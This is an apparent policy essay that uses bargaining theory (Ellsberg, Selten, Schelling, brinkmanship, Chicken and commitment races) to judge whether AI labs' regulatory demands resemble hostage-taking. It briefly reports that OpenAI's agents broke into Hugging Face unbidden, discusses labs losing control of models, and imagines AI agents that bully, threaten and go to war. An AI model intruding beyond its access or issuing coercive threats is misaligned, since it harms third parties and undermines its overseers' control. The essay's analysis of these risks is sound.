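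The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected Nozick's baseline as too unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were used to, but he has only made them a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, calls Frankfurt's alternative the "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's part in them.

For AI, the result depends on how many labs one subtracts. Most of the danger would be gone if there were no frontier labs, but if only one were removed, its rivals would carry on. Amodei makes a subtraction argument for Anthropic, writing that a company run on its principles could make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, evidently disagrees. Axios quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives".

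The philosopher David Zimmerman's account of coercive offers counts against the labs. He imagined a destitute person on an island who is offered work for barely enough to live on. The offer improves the person's position, so it doesn't look like a threat, but Zimmerman would call it coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat. The employer would then be the reason the person has nothing better. OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in Massachusetts and other states look somewhat similar. A company that helps defeat state rules and then offers Congress a gentler federal one has helped create the bad alternative that makes its offer attractive.

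The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Alan Wertheimer's book on coercion as the standard work. In his account, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to make the recipient worse off than he ought to be and leaves him no reasonable choice but to give in. Unlike a kidnapped child's parents, who cannot rewrite the deal, Congress usually has another choice, because it can write a stricter law than the one a lab requested.

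### Critical risk and the concession rule

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture the strategist Daniel Ellsberg first gave in March 1959, works out how likely punishment has to be before a victim should comply. In his model, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts the answer or punishes.

Suppose that complying costs the victim *k*, that punishment costs *L*, and that resisting costs nothing if the threatener does not punish. If the chance of punishment is *p*, a victim who resists expects to lose *pL*. Resisting is therefore better when

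*p* < *k* / *L*.

The victim's critical risk is the chance of punishment at which resisting and complying are equally bad. It equals *k*/*L*, where *k* is the cost of complying and *L* is the loss if punished. If Alice can destroy Bob's savings of $10,000 and demands $10, his critical risk is 0.1%, so even a far-fetched threat could make him pay. If she demands $9,000, it rises to 90%. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses the same figures but divides the cost of complying by the extra loss from defying her, which gives about 0.001 for the small demand and 9 for the large one. In both versions, a threatener does best by making a small demand backed by the threat of a large loss. Ellsberg used a comparable threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, from the same lecture series, to study when a country that fears a nuclear attack would strike first.

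Ellsberg described four ways to make a costly threat believable. Two of them, giving up the choice and attaching a penalty to backing down, match Schelling's. The other two are leaving the victim unsure what would be rational and being or appearing irrational. A frontier lab needs none of these to convince Congress that it will keep building, because building is its business. This is some evidence that the labs are in a different position from Ellsberg's blackmailer.

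Ellsberg's game also assumes that compliance makes the victim safe. With AI, some danger would remain after almost any concession. Write *p*₀ for the chance of a catastrophe after a refusal and *p*₁ for the chance after a concession. Refusing costs *p*₀*L* on average, and conceding costs *p*₁*L* + *k*. Conceding is better only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *k*.

When *p*₁ is zero, this becomes Ellsberg's rule again. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units and the concession a loss of 10. Conceding is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

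| Risk if refused | Risk if granted | Expected loss avoided | Cost of conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11.5% | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 12% | 8% | 40 | 10 | Concede |
| 60% | 59.5% | 5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 2% | 0.5% | 15 | 10 | Concede |

The 2% danger justifies the concession and the 60% danger does not, so a large danger alone is not a reason to concede. An executive who argues that Congress should exempt his company from state law because AI might kill everyone still needs to explain how the exemption would make that catastrophe less likely.

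Counting human extinction as a loss far greater than 1,000 units would not justify every concession that might reduce the risk. If the loss were 100,000 units, a fall in risk of just over a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the same concession, but nobody can estimate AI risk that precisely. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and a law's effect on the risk is even harder to judge. The law could also increase the risk. Immunity from lawsuits might make a lab less careful, so that *p*₁ would be higher than *p*₀. A larger *L* would then strengthen the reason to refuse.

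A refusal also leaves the government free to take other action, so *p*₀ should be the risk under its best alternative. Suppose a lab proposes a bill that combines audits with relief from state law. The audits cost 2 and lower the risk from 12% to 8%. The relief costs 10 and does not affect safety. The whole bill passes the test because it avoids an expected loss of 40 at a cost of 12. A law with only the audits would avoid the same loss at a cost of 2, so Congress should pass that instead if it has the votes. Unlike a family, which cannot make a kidnapper release the hostage for part of the ransom, Congress can require audits without giving the lab the rest of what it wanted.

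### Selten's kidnapper

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, published a model in 1976 that explains why a family might pay even when killing the hostage would gain the kidnapper nothing. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it and extend it. The game goes as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage, and if so demands a ransom *D*.
2. The family offers an amount *C*, which can be anything from zero to *D*.
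3. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in a fit of irrationality, with a probability that depends on the offer.
4. If that does not happen, he calmly chooses whether to take the money and release the hostage or to kill.
5. The police catch him with probability *q*.

Selten solved the game from the end backwards. A calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing brings no ransom and a punishment at least as severe. If calm choices were all that mattered, the family would offer nothing and the kidnapper would release the hostage anyway. The threat works only because of the risk of an irrational killing, which Selten set at

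α = *a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The risk is zero if the family offers the whole ransom and rises steadily to *a* if it offers nothing.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, the hostage's death would cost the family 900, and the police catch the kidnapper a quarter of the time. The family does best to pay any demand up to 400 in full. If the kidnapper asks for 800, it offers only 200 and accepts a 37.5% risk that he kills the hostage. At 1,200 or more it offers nothing, and the risk is 50%. The kidnapper therefore asks for 400, the most the family will pay in full. He keeps 300 of it on average, because the police recover the money if they catch him.

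Better policing raises the ransom in the kidnappings that still happen, but makes kidnapping less attractive. If the police catch half of all kidnappers, the demand rises to 600, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so is willing to pay more. The kidnapper's average take is still 300, but he is now twice as likely to be punished. Kidnapping is therefore worthwhile only if he considers the punishment as bad as losing less than 600, compared with 1,200 in the first case.

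The irrational killing has some basis in psychology, although it looks like a device to make the mathematics work. *Credible Threats* (2025) argues that anger and frustration can make otherwise empty threats credible. People who get less than they expected may punish someone even when doing so leaves them worse off. The paper contrasts this with Schelling's approach, which assumed that the threatener could commit himself.

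When Congress rejects a lab's request for regulation, the lab's AI systems do not become more likely to escape. A frustrated executive could respond by cutting the safety team's budget, much like Selten's irrational kidnapper, but none of the lab leaders' documents since 2023 contains a threat to do so. Granting the request could lower the risk only through what the law requires, for example if an auditor finds a fault before release.

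This suggests testing a demand by imagining that the speaker gets something else of equal value instead. A kidnapper who wants cash would probably accept gold, and the hostage would be just as safe. A lab that got a tax break instead of an audit law would be richer, but its models would be no safer. If a lab offered to be more careful in exchange for something unrelated to safety, the hostage model would start to fit.

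Iqbal, Masson and Abbott changed one of Selten's assumptions by letting the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills the hostage. Releasing the hostage remains the better choice if the police catch killers more often, but killing can become rational if they more often catch kidnappers who release their hostages. AI regulators face a version of this problem even when no lab is making a threat, because labs have a reason to conceal incidents if reporting one is more likely to lead to a penalty than concealing it.

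### Why a pledge never to concede can fail

Many governments say they never negotiate with hostage-takers, reasoning that attackers who know they will get nothing have no reason to attack. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) investigated when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy in advance. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the 1988 game in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on deterrence, which determines how often an attempt to take hostages fails. The attackers then estimate their chances of taking hostages and of winning a concession, and go ahead if they expect to gain.

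Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers gain 10 if the government concedes, lose 2 if they take hostages and it refuses, and lose 4 if the attempt fails, which happens half the time. If they believe the government's pledge not to concede, they expect to lose 3 and do not attack. If they expect it to concede once they have hostages, they expect to gain 3 and attack. More security would also deter them, because if four attempts in five failed, they would expect to lose 1.2 even against a government that always conceded.

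Lapan and Sandler showed that the pledge works only if four things are true:

- The attackers believe the pledge.
- The government knows in advance what refusing would cost it.
- The attackers gain only if they win a concession.
- Deterrence spending is high enough to keep attackers from taking hostages successfully.

Sandler and Arce doubt all of them in practice. A government may find the hostages too valuable to lose and no longer want to carry out the policy it sincerely announced. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Lapan and Sandler concluded that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty for giving in, to make its pledge hold. They also studied how concern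 for its reputation can help a government that expects further attacks.

A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose it pledges never to exempt a lab from liability, and a cyberattack then shuts down hospitals. If the only model able to repair the damage quickly belongs to a lab that demands an exemption first, the government may well give in. It could prepare by securing the hospitals or by passing a law that requires labs to help in an emergency. Either measure would reduce the harm from refusing the lab's demand, which would make the pledge more believable.

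Fanatical attackers may welcome publicity or martyrdom and therefore gain from an attack even if the government refuses. In the invented example, if the publicity from a refusal were worth 6 to them and they lost nothing from a failed attempt, they would expect to gain 3 even while fully believing the pledge.

The same is true of anyone who has an independent reason to do the harmful act. Suppose that the act is worth *g* to the person who does it, leaving any concession aside, that the concession is worth *v*, and that the chance of getting it is *r*. The person acts if

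*g* + *rv* > 0.

A firm policy of refusal reduces *r* to zero, which stops only people for whom *g* is negative, meaning those who would act solely to extract something. Building frontier AI has grown "enormously lucrative", according to Axios, so *g* is well above zero for the labs, and Congress cannot stop them from building by refusing to pass the laws they request. If a lab also took some extra risk purely to increase the pressure on Congress, refusal could discourage that extra risk.

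The concession rule should count the prospect of further demands as part of the cost. Experience with kidnappers suggests that paying ransoms encourages more kidnapping. If each concession to a lab had an 80% chance of bringing another demand of the same size, with no further safety in return, the expected cost would be 50 instead of 10, and the fall in risk from 12% to 8% would no longer justify conceding. But this correction applies to demands for privileges. Granting a lab's request for auditors in its own offices is unlikely to prompt other companies to ask for the same.

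Carrying out a threat against one target can be worthwhile if other targets are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, because burning down that target's shop makes the other nineteen comply. A lab could use this tactic with state legislatures by withdrawing its product from the first state that passed a strict audit law. The tactic would not work with a global catastrophe, which would leave no other targets to influence and would probably destroy the lab as well.

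### Bargaining that gives threats less weight

Some theorists have looked for ways to divide gains so that nobody benefits from acquiring the means to hurt others. One proposal, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, applies to players who can pay each other and who measure everything in the same currency. In the simplest version, one player acts and the other can only pay.

Suppose a lab can build carelessly, which is worth 40 to the lab and −100 to the public, or carefully, which is worth 30 to the lab and −20 to the public. Careful building has the higher combined value, 10 rather than −60. Under the ROSE value, the public pays the lab 10, just enough to make careful building as attractive to the lab as careless building. The lab ends up with 40 and the public with −30.

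Suppose the lab has a third option, a button that would leave the public 1,000 worse off and gain the lab nothing. The ROSE value stays the same, because the lab had no reason of its own to press the button. An older rule, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, gives each side half of the best joint total, plus or minus half of the advantage one side would have in an all-out fight. Under that rule, the button would raise the lab's payoff from 75 to 505, so a company that expected governments to bargain this way would have a strong incentive to build it.

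Advocates may like how the ROSE value treats the button, but under it the public still pays the lab 10 to build carefully, because the lab would otherwise have built carelessly for its own profit. In Nozick's terms, the ROSE value is measured from what the lab would do anyway rather than from what it ought to do. A law against careless building would change that starting point, so the lab would have to build carefully at its own expense and the public would keep its 10.

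The rule also makes demanding assumptions. Both sides must know what each outcome is worth to the other, which is unrealistic when a lab knows far more about its models than Congress does, and they must be able to make and keep agreements about payment. With more than two parties, the value is an average over every order in which they might take the initiative, so it soon becomes hard to calculate as parties are added.

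The ROSE value's protection against threats is also incomplete. It covers a button that does the same damage whatever the victim chooses, but conditional threats can still benefit the threatener. A kidnapper, for example, threatens to hurt the hostage only if the family refuses his demand. What the threatener can extract is limited by how much he could gain for himself, however much damage he could do. This improves on the CoCo value, but it would not make a government immune to a lab that really did take hostages.

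### The three kinds of demand

The four conditions give different results for restraints on the speaker's own lab, restraints on rivals and privileges for the speaker.

| Condition | Restraints on the speaker's own lab | Restraints on rivals | Privileges for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker controls the harm | In part | No, the rivals do | In part |
| The harm depends on refusal | Only because a safeguard would be missing | Only because rivals would go unchecked | No lab has said so |
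| The speaker would not do it otherwise | Not met, since the lab builds for its own reasons | Not met | Not met on present evidence |
| The concession benefits the speaker at others' cost | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |

The case for the hostage reading rests mainly on lab leaders' control over the danger. Amodei writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A lab leader who believes this cannot also present the danger as a force of nature, because he controls some of it.

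Lab leaders usually answer that competition leaves them no choice. The Alignment Forum post on extortion gives a reason to be suspicious of this answer. Negotiators often say they would like to be reasonable but cannot control their army, or that their president is crazy and needs a concession. They are trying to make the other side see harm from the negotiators' own side as the default, so that they seem to be helping to prevent it. "We would slow down, but our rivals won't" can serve the same purpose, even when it is true. When labs also lobby against audits, the comparison with Zimmerman's island employer is hard to dismiss.

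However, no lab says it will race because a government refused it something. The labs have also restrained themselves without getting anything in return. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that it was working on a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which no government had required. These steps are modest, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in preventing another embarrassment. Still, they are some evidence against the comparison with hostage-taking, because kidnappers do not usually release hostages before anyone has offered to pay.

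Restraints on the speaker's own lab fit the hostage model worst, though some leave more room for self-interest than others. In July 2026 Axios compared Amodei's proposed agency, which could block releases, with two alternatives. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The federal government would supervise it, and reviews before release would be voluntary at first. Altman proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies would have more influence over a body they funded, so advocates have more reason to examine Hassabis's version for hidden advantages. But all three leaders aimed their proposals at the small class of frontier models that their own companies build.

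Critics reply that strict rules can benefit the company that asks for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, describing his fears as convenient for crushing competitors and arguing that someone with so much money at stake deserves scepticism. If the critics are right, the request meets the condition about who benefits but still fails the others, because Anthropic would not be creating the danger in order to get the rules. The critics are describing regulatory capture, and the remedy is to change the rule, for instance by exempting small firms or having an independent body run the tests.

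Restraints on rivals, such as chip export controls, fail the first condition because the speaker does not control what its rivals do. Advocates can apply the concession rule directly, counting any damage to the chance of an agreement with China as a drawback.

Privileges come closest to a ransom because the speaker benefits while the public bears the burden. Relief from state law is the clearest example. A privilege is also the concession least likely to reduce the risk, so under the rule, advocates should usually oppose it whether or not they call it a ransom. An antitrust exemption that let labs slow down together could be an exception if the slowdown were real and outsiders could verify it.

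A change in a lab's conduct could reverse these judgements. Suppose a lab had been waiting 60 days before using each new model for research, cut the wait to ten days after Congress rejected its request for immunity, and then offered to restore the longer wait in exchange for a second vote. The lab would control the harm, link it to the refusal, act in a way it had not otherwise chosen, and seek a benefit at the public's expense. Advocates who had supported its earlier requests would have good reason to urge Congress not to concede.

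## Chicken and brinkmanship: where they fit and where they fail

The lab in that last example and Congress would each be waiting for the other to give way. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both get their worst result.

The lab in the example is demanding a privilege, immunity from lawsuits. It yields by restoring its 60-day wait without getting immunity, and stands firm by refusing to restore the wait unless it gets immunity. Congress yields by granting immunity and stands firm by refusing. If both yield, they settle on a law that requires every frontier lab to wait 60 days and includes limited protection from lawsuits. If neither yields, the lab goes on using each new model after ten days and a disaster follows. The table gives the lab's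 payoff first and Congress's second.

| | Congress yields | Congress stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Lab stands firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The lab does better to yield if it expects Congress to stand firm (a payoff of 2 instead of 0), and to stand firm if it expects Congress to yield (4 instead of 3). Congress faces the same choice. There are therefore two equilibria in which one side yields and the other stands firm, and the payoffs don't determine which side yields.

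### How the size of the crash matters

In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random between yielding and standing firm. Suppose Congress yields with probability *q*. The lab's expected payoff is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, if it yields, and 4*q* if it stands firm. The lab will randomize only if these are equal, which happens when *q* is 2/3. The same calculation applies to Congress, so each side yields with probability 2/3, and they crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. On average each gets about 2.67, less than the 3 it would get if both yielded.

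Now suppose the crash is worth −10 to each side instead of 0. Standing firm gives the lab 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which equals 2 + *q* only when *q* is 12/13. The chance of a crash falls to 1/169, or about 0.6%. Standing firm is now worth the risk only if the other side is almost certain to yield, so both sides yield more often in equilibrium.

It would be unwise to rely on the apparent implication that a standoff over AI becomes safer as people come to fear the disaster more. In this kind of equilibrium, each side yields just often enough to leave the other with no clear best choice, so its behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If Congress values the crash at −10 and the lab still values it at 0, Congress yields two times in three, as before, while the lab now yields 12 times in 13. Congress's fear makes the lab yield more often, whereas in a real negotiation one would expect the more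 frightened side to give way. An advocate who convinces Congress that AI could kill everyone, without also convincing it that immunity would not help, may push it towards the equilibrium in which it always yields.

### Winning by giving up the choice

A driver can win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out the window while the other driver watches. Likewise, once Congress knows that the lab cannot yield, it has to choose between payoffs of 2 and 0, so it takes the 2. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, the first person to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only accept it or get nothing.

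Few people have a phrase like that available, so they have to change their situation instead. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy must then decide what to do about soldiers who can only fight. Schelling borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the point at which only one party can still prevent a collision. In a standoff, the advantage often goes to whoever leaves that chance to the other side. Delegation can work the same way. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

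Money already spent on data centres does not by itself bind a lab the way a burned bridge would, because the lab can use the same chips to sell its existing models while it waits 60 days to use the new one. Debt binds the lab more tightly, because it may need revenue from the next model to make fixed payments. But Schelling noticed that a contract with a third party often just moves the negotiation to that party, who can agree to release the person bound by it. Lenders who would lose heavily if a lab defaulted have a reason to give it more time, so Congress need not treat the lab's payment deadlines as fixed.

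Duties to shareholders mostly discourage voluntary restraint. If investors would replace a chief executive for trying to shut the company down, he can truthfully say that stopping is not up to him. Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials can no longer accept a low offer. An executive who promises investors rapid growth may end up similarly constrained, intentionally or not. But shareholders cannot require a company to break the law, so a statute imposing the 60-day wait would free the executive from this pressure. This is one reason a lab leader might sincerely want one.

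Public statements are a weaker commitment. A leader who announces that his company will never pause risks embarrassment if it does. But Schelling pointed out that a commitment loses force if the person who made it has an excuse for backing down. A player trying to win at Chicken would therefore avoid having one, but Amodei left himself an excuse when he rejected a pause while conceding that Anthropic might come to think safe AI is impossible.

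The government's strongest commitments are statutes. In Schelling's example, foreign governments expect an American president who is free to make any deal to give way in the end. They are less likely to expect this of a president whose position is fixed by law, if Congress clearly won't meet again in time to change it. Congress can use the same method with labs by giving an agency power to test and block models but no power to grant immunity. The agency's officials would then have nothing to trade, however hard a lab pressed them. Schelling thought that protection against extortion often depends on being unable to negotiate. He described tariff negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and automobiles, so they cannot respond to a threat about anything else. Congress can still amend the statute, so it binds the agency more firmly than it binds Congress.

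Deadlines matter because delay usually favours whoever prefers things as they are. If Congress passes nothing, frontier labs can keep training models, so a lab that dislikes a proposed restraint can wait. Congress could reverse this with a law forbidding training above a certain size after a fixed date without an agency's approval. The lab would then need the agency to act and would lose by stalling.

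### Threats that leave something to chance

Nobody would believe a lab that threatened to destroy the world unless Congress granted it immunity, because the lab would be destroyed too. Schelling illustrates his solution to this problem with two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it *might* tip over, the other may well start rowing.

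Schelling then imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner sets it running and shows the enemy that it has a small chance of starting a nuclear war each day, that the owner cannot stop it, and that it will switch itself off only when the enemy complies. The owner does not have to convince anyone that he would choose war. Even a small risk builds up over time. At 1% a week, it reaches almost 10% after ten weeks and about 41% after a year.

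Brinkmanship is the tactic of deliberately raising a shared risk that nobody fully controls, so that the other side gives way. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him. A threat to jump on purpose from a safe spot at a cliff edge would be different and much less believable.

The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models it as a game of Chicken played in real time. After the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy's advisers voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade over an air strike. Kennedy's public demand set no deadline, and the advisers soon worried that the Soviets could stall. Meanwhile, both leaders were losing control of events. A Soviet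 crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, and Moscow twice drafted and then cancelled orders that would have let its commander on the island use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion.

The Soviet leadership had decided on the first day of the public crisis not to let it lead to war, but the Americans did not know this. The crisis ended with the Soviets withdrawing their missiles, and Kennedy promising not to invade Cuba and privately offering to remove American missiles from Turkey. Because both sides made concessions, the outcome was closer to 3, 3 in the table than to a victory for one driver.

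Dixit and colleagues call brinkmanship a "controlled loss of control". The threatener chooses how likely the disaster is but gives up control over whether it happens, and should use the smallest risk that will work. Suppose the lab creates a probability *p* of a crash, worth −10 to Congress, if Congress refuses its demand, and backs down if the crash doesn't happen. Refusing then gives Congress 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Once *p* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%, this is less than the 2 Congress gets from yielding. If the crash were worth 0, the lab would need a risk of more than 50%, so a worse disaster lets a brinkman succeed with a smaller risk.

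The tactic is still a gamble for the lab, because Congress may refuse however high the risk is. Suppose the lab creates a 15% risk. If there is a 25% chance that Congress will refuse regardless, the lab's expected payoff is about 3.05, compared with 2 from giving way at the start. If the chance is 60%, the expected payoff is 1.72, and the lab would do better not to try. The break-even point is about 53%. A Congress with a record of refusing privileges could therefore discourage a lab from raising the risk to get one.

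*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, in *International Security*, points out that leaders' emotions can bring chance into a crisis in ways the rational model of brinkmanship does not predict. Brinkmanship also depends on the idea that governments can stumble into a great war that none of them chose, and RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses historians' objections to that idea. The equivalent assumption is easier to accept for AI, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI having decided that they should.

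### Pressure or by-product

Frontier labs meet only part of the definition of brinkmanship, in that they create a shared risk they do not fully control. A brinkman creates the risk to pressure someone, and it ends when that person complies. The labs create it while competing with each other, and would continue to do so even if Congress granted them all immunity.

Publicity is less helpful in telling the two apart. A brinkman needs the other side to see the danger, while a company that endangers people as a by-product usually has reason to play it down. Lab leaders often talk about the danger, which fits brinkmanship better, but none has presented it as a consequence of refusing their demands.

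Schelling noted that a risk can influence an opponent even when nobody has consciously used it as a threat. If members of Congress grant a lab an exemption because they are frightened, the lab may learn that frightening them works. It might then take its next risk partly to frighten them. Advocates should therefore watch for signs of this, such as a lab skipping a safety test just before a vote.

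Whether brinkmanship makes sense also depends on what the lab is demanding. It could make sense for a lab that wanted immunity or relief from state law, but it makes little sense as a way to get evaluators into the lab's own offices, since the lab would be taking more risk to win closer supervision of the risks it takes.

### When yielding does not prevent the crash

In Chicken, the driver who swerves is humiliated but survives, whereas a government that yields to a lab could still face disaster. The lab could lose control of a model even after a 60-day wait, or immunity from lawsuits could make it less careful. A rival could also cause the disaster.

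In the first table, the crash was certain if neither side yielded. For AI, it is more realistic to treat that 0 as the average value of a standoff that may or may not end in disaster, and to value the disaster itself at −10. Suppose that after Congress yields, disaster still follows with probability *r*. Yielding is then worth

2(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 2 − 12*r*.

This falls below 0 once *r* exceeds 1/6 (about 17%). At 25%, yielding is worth −1, and Congress does better by refusing, whatever the lab does.

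If only Congress is in this position, its refusal becomes credible because yielding would gain it nothing. A lab that understands this still prefers a payoff of 2 to one of 0, so it restores the wait without getting immunity. Evidence that a privilege would not make the public safer therefore helps Congress bargain as well as judge the demand.

The result is worse if yielding doesn't make the lab safe either. If the lab restores its wait without a law that binds its rivals, they may carry on and cause the disaster anyway. Suppose the lab's payoff from yielding alone also falls to −1.

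| | Congress yields | Congress stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab yields** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Lab stands firm** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma rather than Chicken. Each side does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so both stand firm and get 0, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Committing to stand firm, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel, does not help in this game because the other player was going to stand firm anyway. A player who commits unconditionally to yielding ends up with −1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but that cooperation can become stable if each player commits to it on condition that the other does too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a set of such conditional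 commitments can amount to a joint agreement, much like a contract.

This makes restraints on rivals look more useful. If a rule that slowed every lab cut the remaining risk from 25% to 10%, yielding would be worth 0.8 instead of −1, and the game would be Chicken again. The rules Amodei wants for all frontier labs protect the leader's advantage, but they could also make it safe for a lab to hold back.

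But the second table makes the questionable assumption that a player who stands firm while the other yields would escape the disaster, and so gives that player 4. If the player would suffer the disaster too, the payoff becomes 4(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, which is only 0.5 when *r* is 25%. Each side would then rather cooperate for 3 than exploit the other for 0.5, and would stand firm only out of fear that the other might. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if sure that the other will. A lab is in a prisoner's dilemma if it dismisses the danger or expects to escape it, but may be in a stag hunt if it believes its own warnings. In a stag hunt, reassurance and inspections do more good than threats.

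Models of competing developers contain the same shared danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that pauses is still exposed to whatever the leading firm does. Even a pause by the leader does not end the danger at once, because its existing capabilities are still ahead of what safety research can handle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a cost to both a developer and its rival, and finds that if the cost is high enough, pausing can be in each state's own interest.

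These examples show how easily a change in payoffs turns one game into another. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to match 604 AI risks involving several parties to six classic games, and each risk fitted three games on average. They chose games in which both players face the same payoffs, reasoning that a regulator and a firm face the same underlying dilemma despite their unequal power. That simplification suits a test of how AI models choose, but it would mislead Congress here, because whether yielding is unsafe for one side or for both determines whether standing firm gets the wait restored or leaves everyone in a standoff.

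If Congress traded a privilege for safety, it could reduce the danger of yielding by granting the privilege a little at a time. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Sonin 2008) models an aggressor who demands concessions under threat of war when neither side can bind itself. A continuing stream of payments keeps the peace better than a single large one, because the aggressor always has future payments to lose. Congress could apply the same idea by protecting a lab from lawsuits for one year at a time and renewing the protection only if auditors confirmed the lab's safeguards.

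### When both sides hurry to commit

If the first player to commit wins, everyone has a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong among future AI systems that choose purely by expected consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats that are likely to work and give in to credible threats from others. Each wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done, and therefore before it has thought carefully. If two of them throw out their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

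Good intentions do not remove the problem. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tried to answer this worry, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now suggests only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

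Labs and advocates could get into a similar race. Suppose advocates persuade a majority in Congress to pledge never to vote for a bill that overrides any state AI law. In the same week, a lab promises its investors to support only a bill that sets one national standard. Each side hopes the other will adjust, but neither hears about the other's pledge in time. Schelling described this problem with two people bargaining by post, whose binding letters cross and commit them to incompatible positions. Labs and advocates could lose an audit law that both wanted. If each side's attempt to bind itself works 70% of the time, independently of the other's, both will be bound 49% of the time.

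The wording of such pledges matters, as it did for Kokotajlo's two AI systems. Amodei's outline lets states go further in most areas, but an advocate who has pledged to oppose every override would have to reject a bill based on it, even if the few exceptions were trivial and the audits excellent. A pledge to oppose only overrides that weaken a safety requirement would still rule out the privilege that advocates fear, while leaving them free to accept other overrides.

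Repeated bargaining can soften these conflicts. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide something valuable. Each can commit to a demand at a small loss, and if their demands are incompatible, both get nothing in that round. In a single round, the only demand worth committing to is the whole amount. The outcome can change when each settlement becomes the starting point for the next round, because accepting an unfair deal then weakens a player's later position. If both players are patient and the loss from committing is small, there are equilibria in which they demand equal shares almost every time.

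Legislation is somewhat like this, since a lab that wins an exemption this year will cite it next year, and Congress knows that. But the players in Pei's model lose only one round's value when they clash, and they can try again in the next round. That fits a failed bill much better than an AI catastrophe. Advocates can reasonably let a bad bill die if a better one may follow and waiting doesn't add much to the risk.

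Schelling also suggested that when two sides have already committed themselves to incompatible positions, it can help to show the opponent that a moderate concession is consistent with what he promised, so that he can make it without appearing to surrender. An advocate might point out to the lab that a federal audit rule that applies in every state already gives it much of the single standard it promised investors, even if some states go further. The lab could then support the bill without the override.

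## Models of the race between labs, and the offer to stop if others stop

A lab that supported such a bill could still refuse to slow down until Congress passed it, arguing that its rivals would carry on. Lab leaders usually defend themselves this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios.

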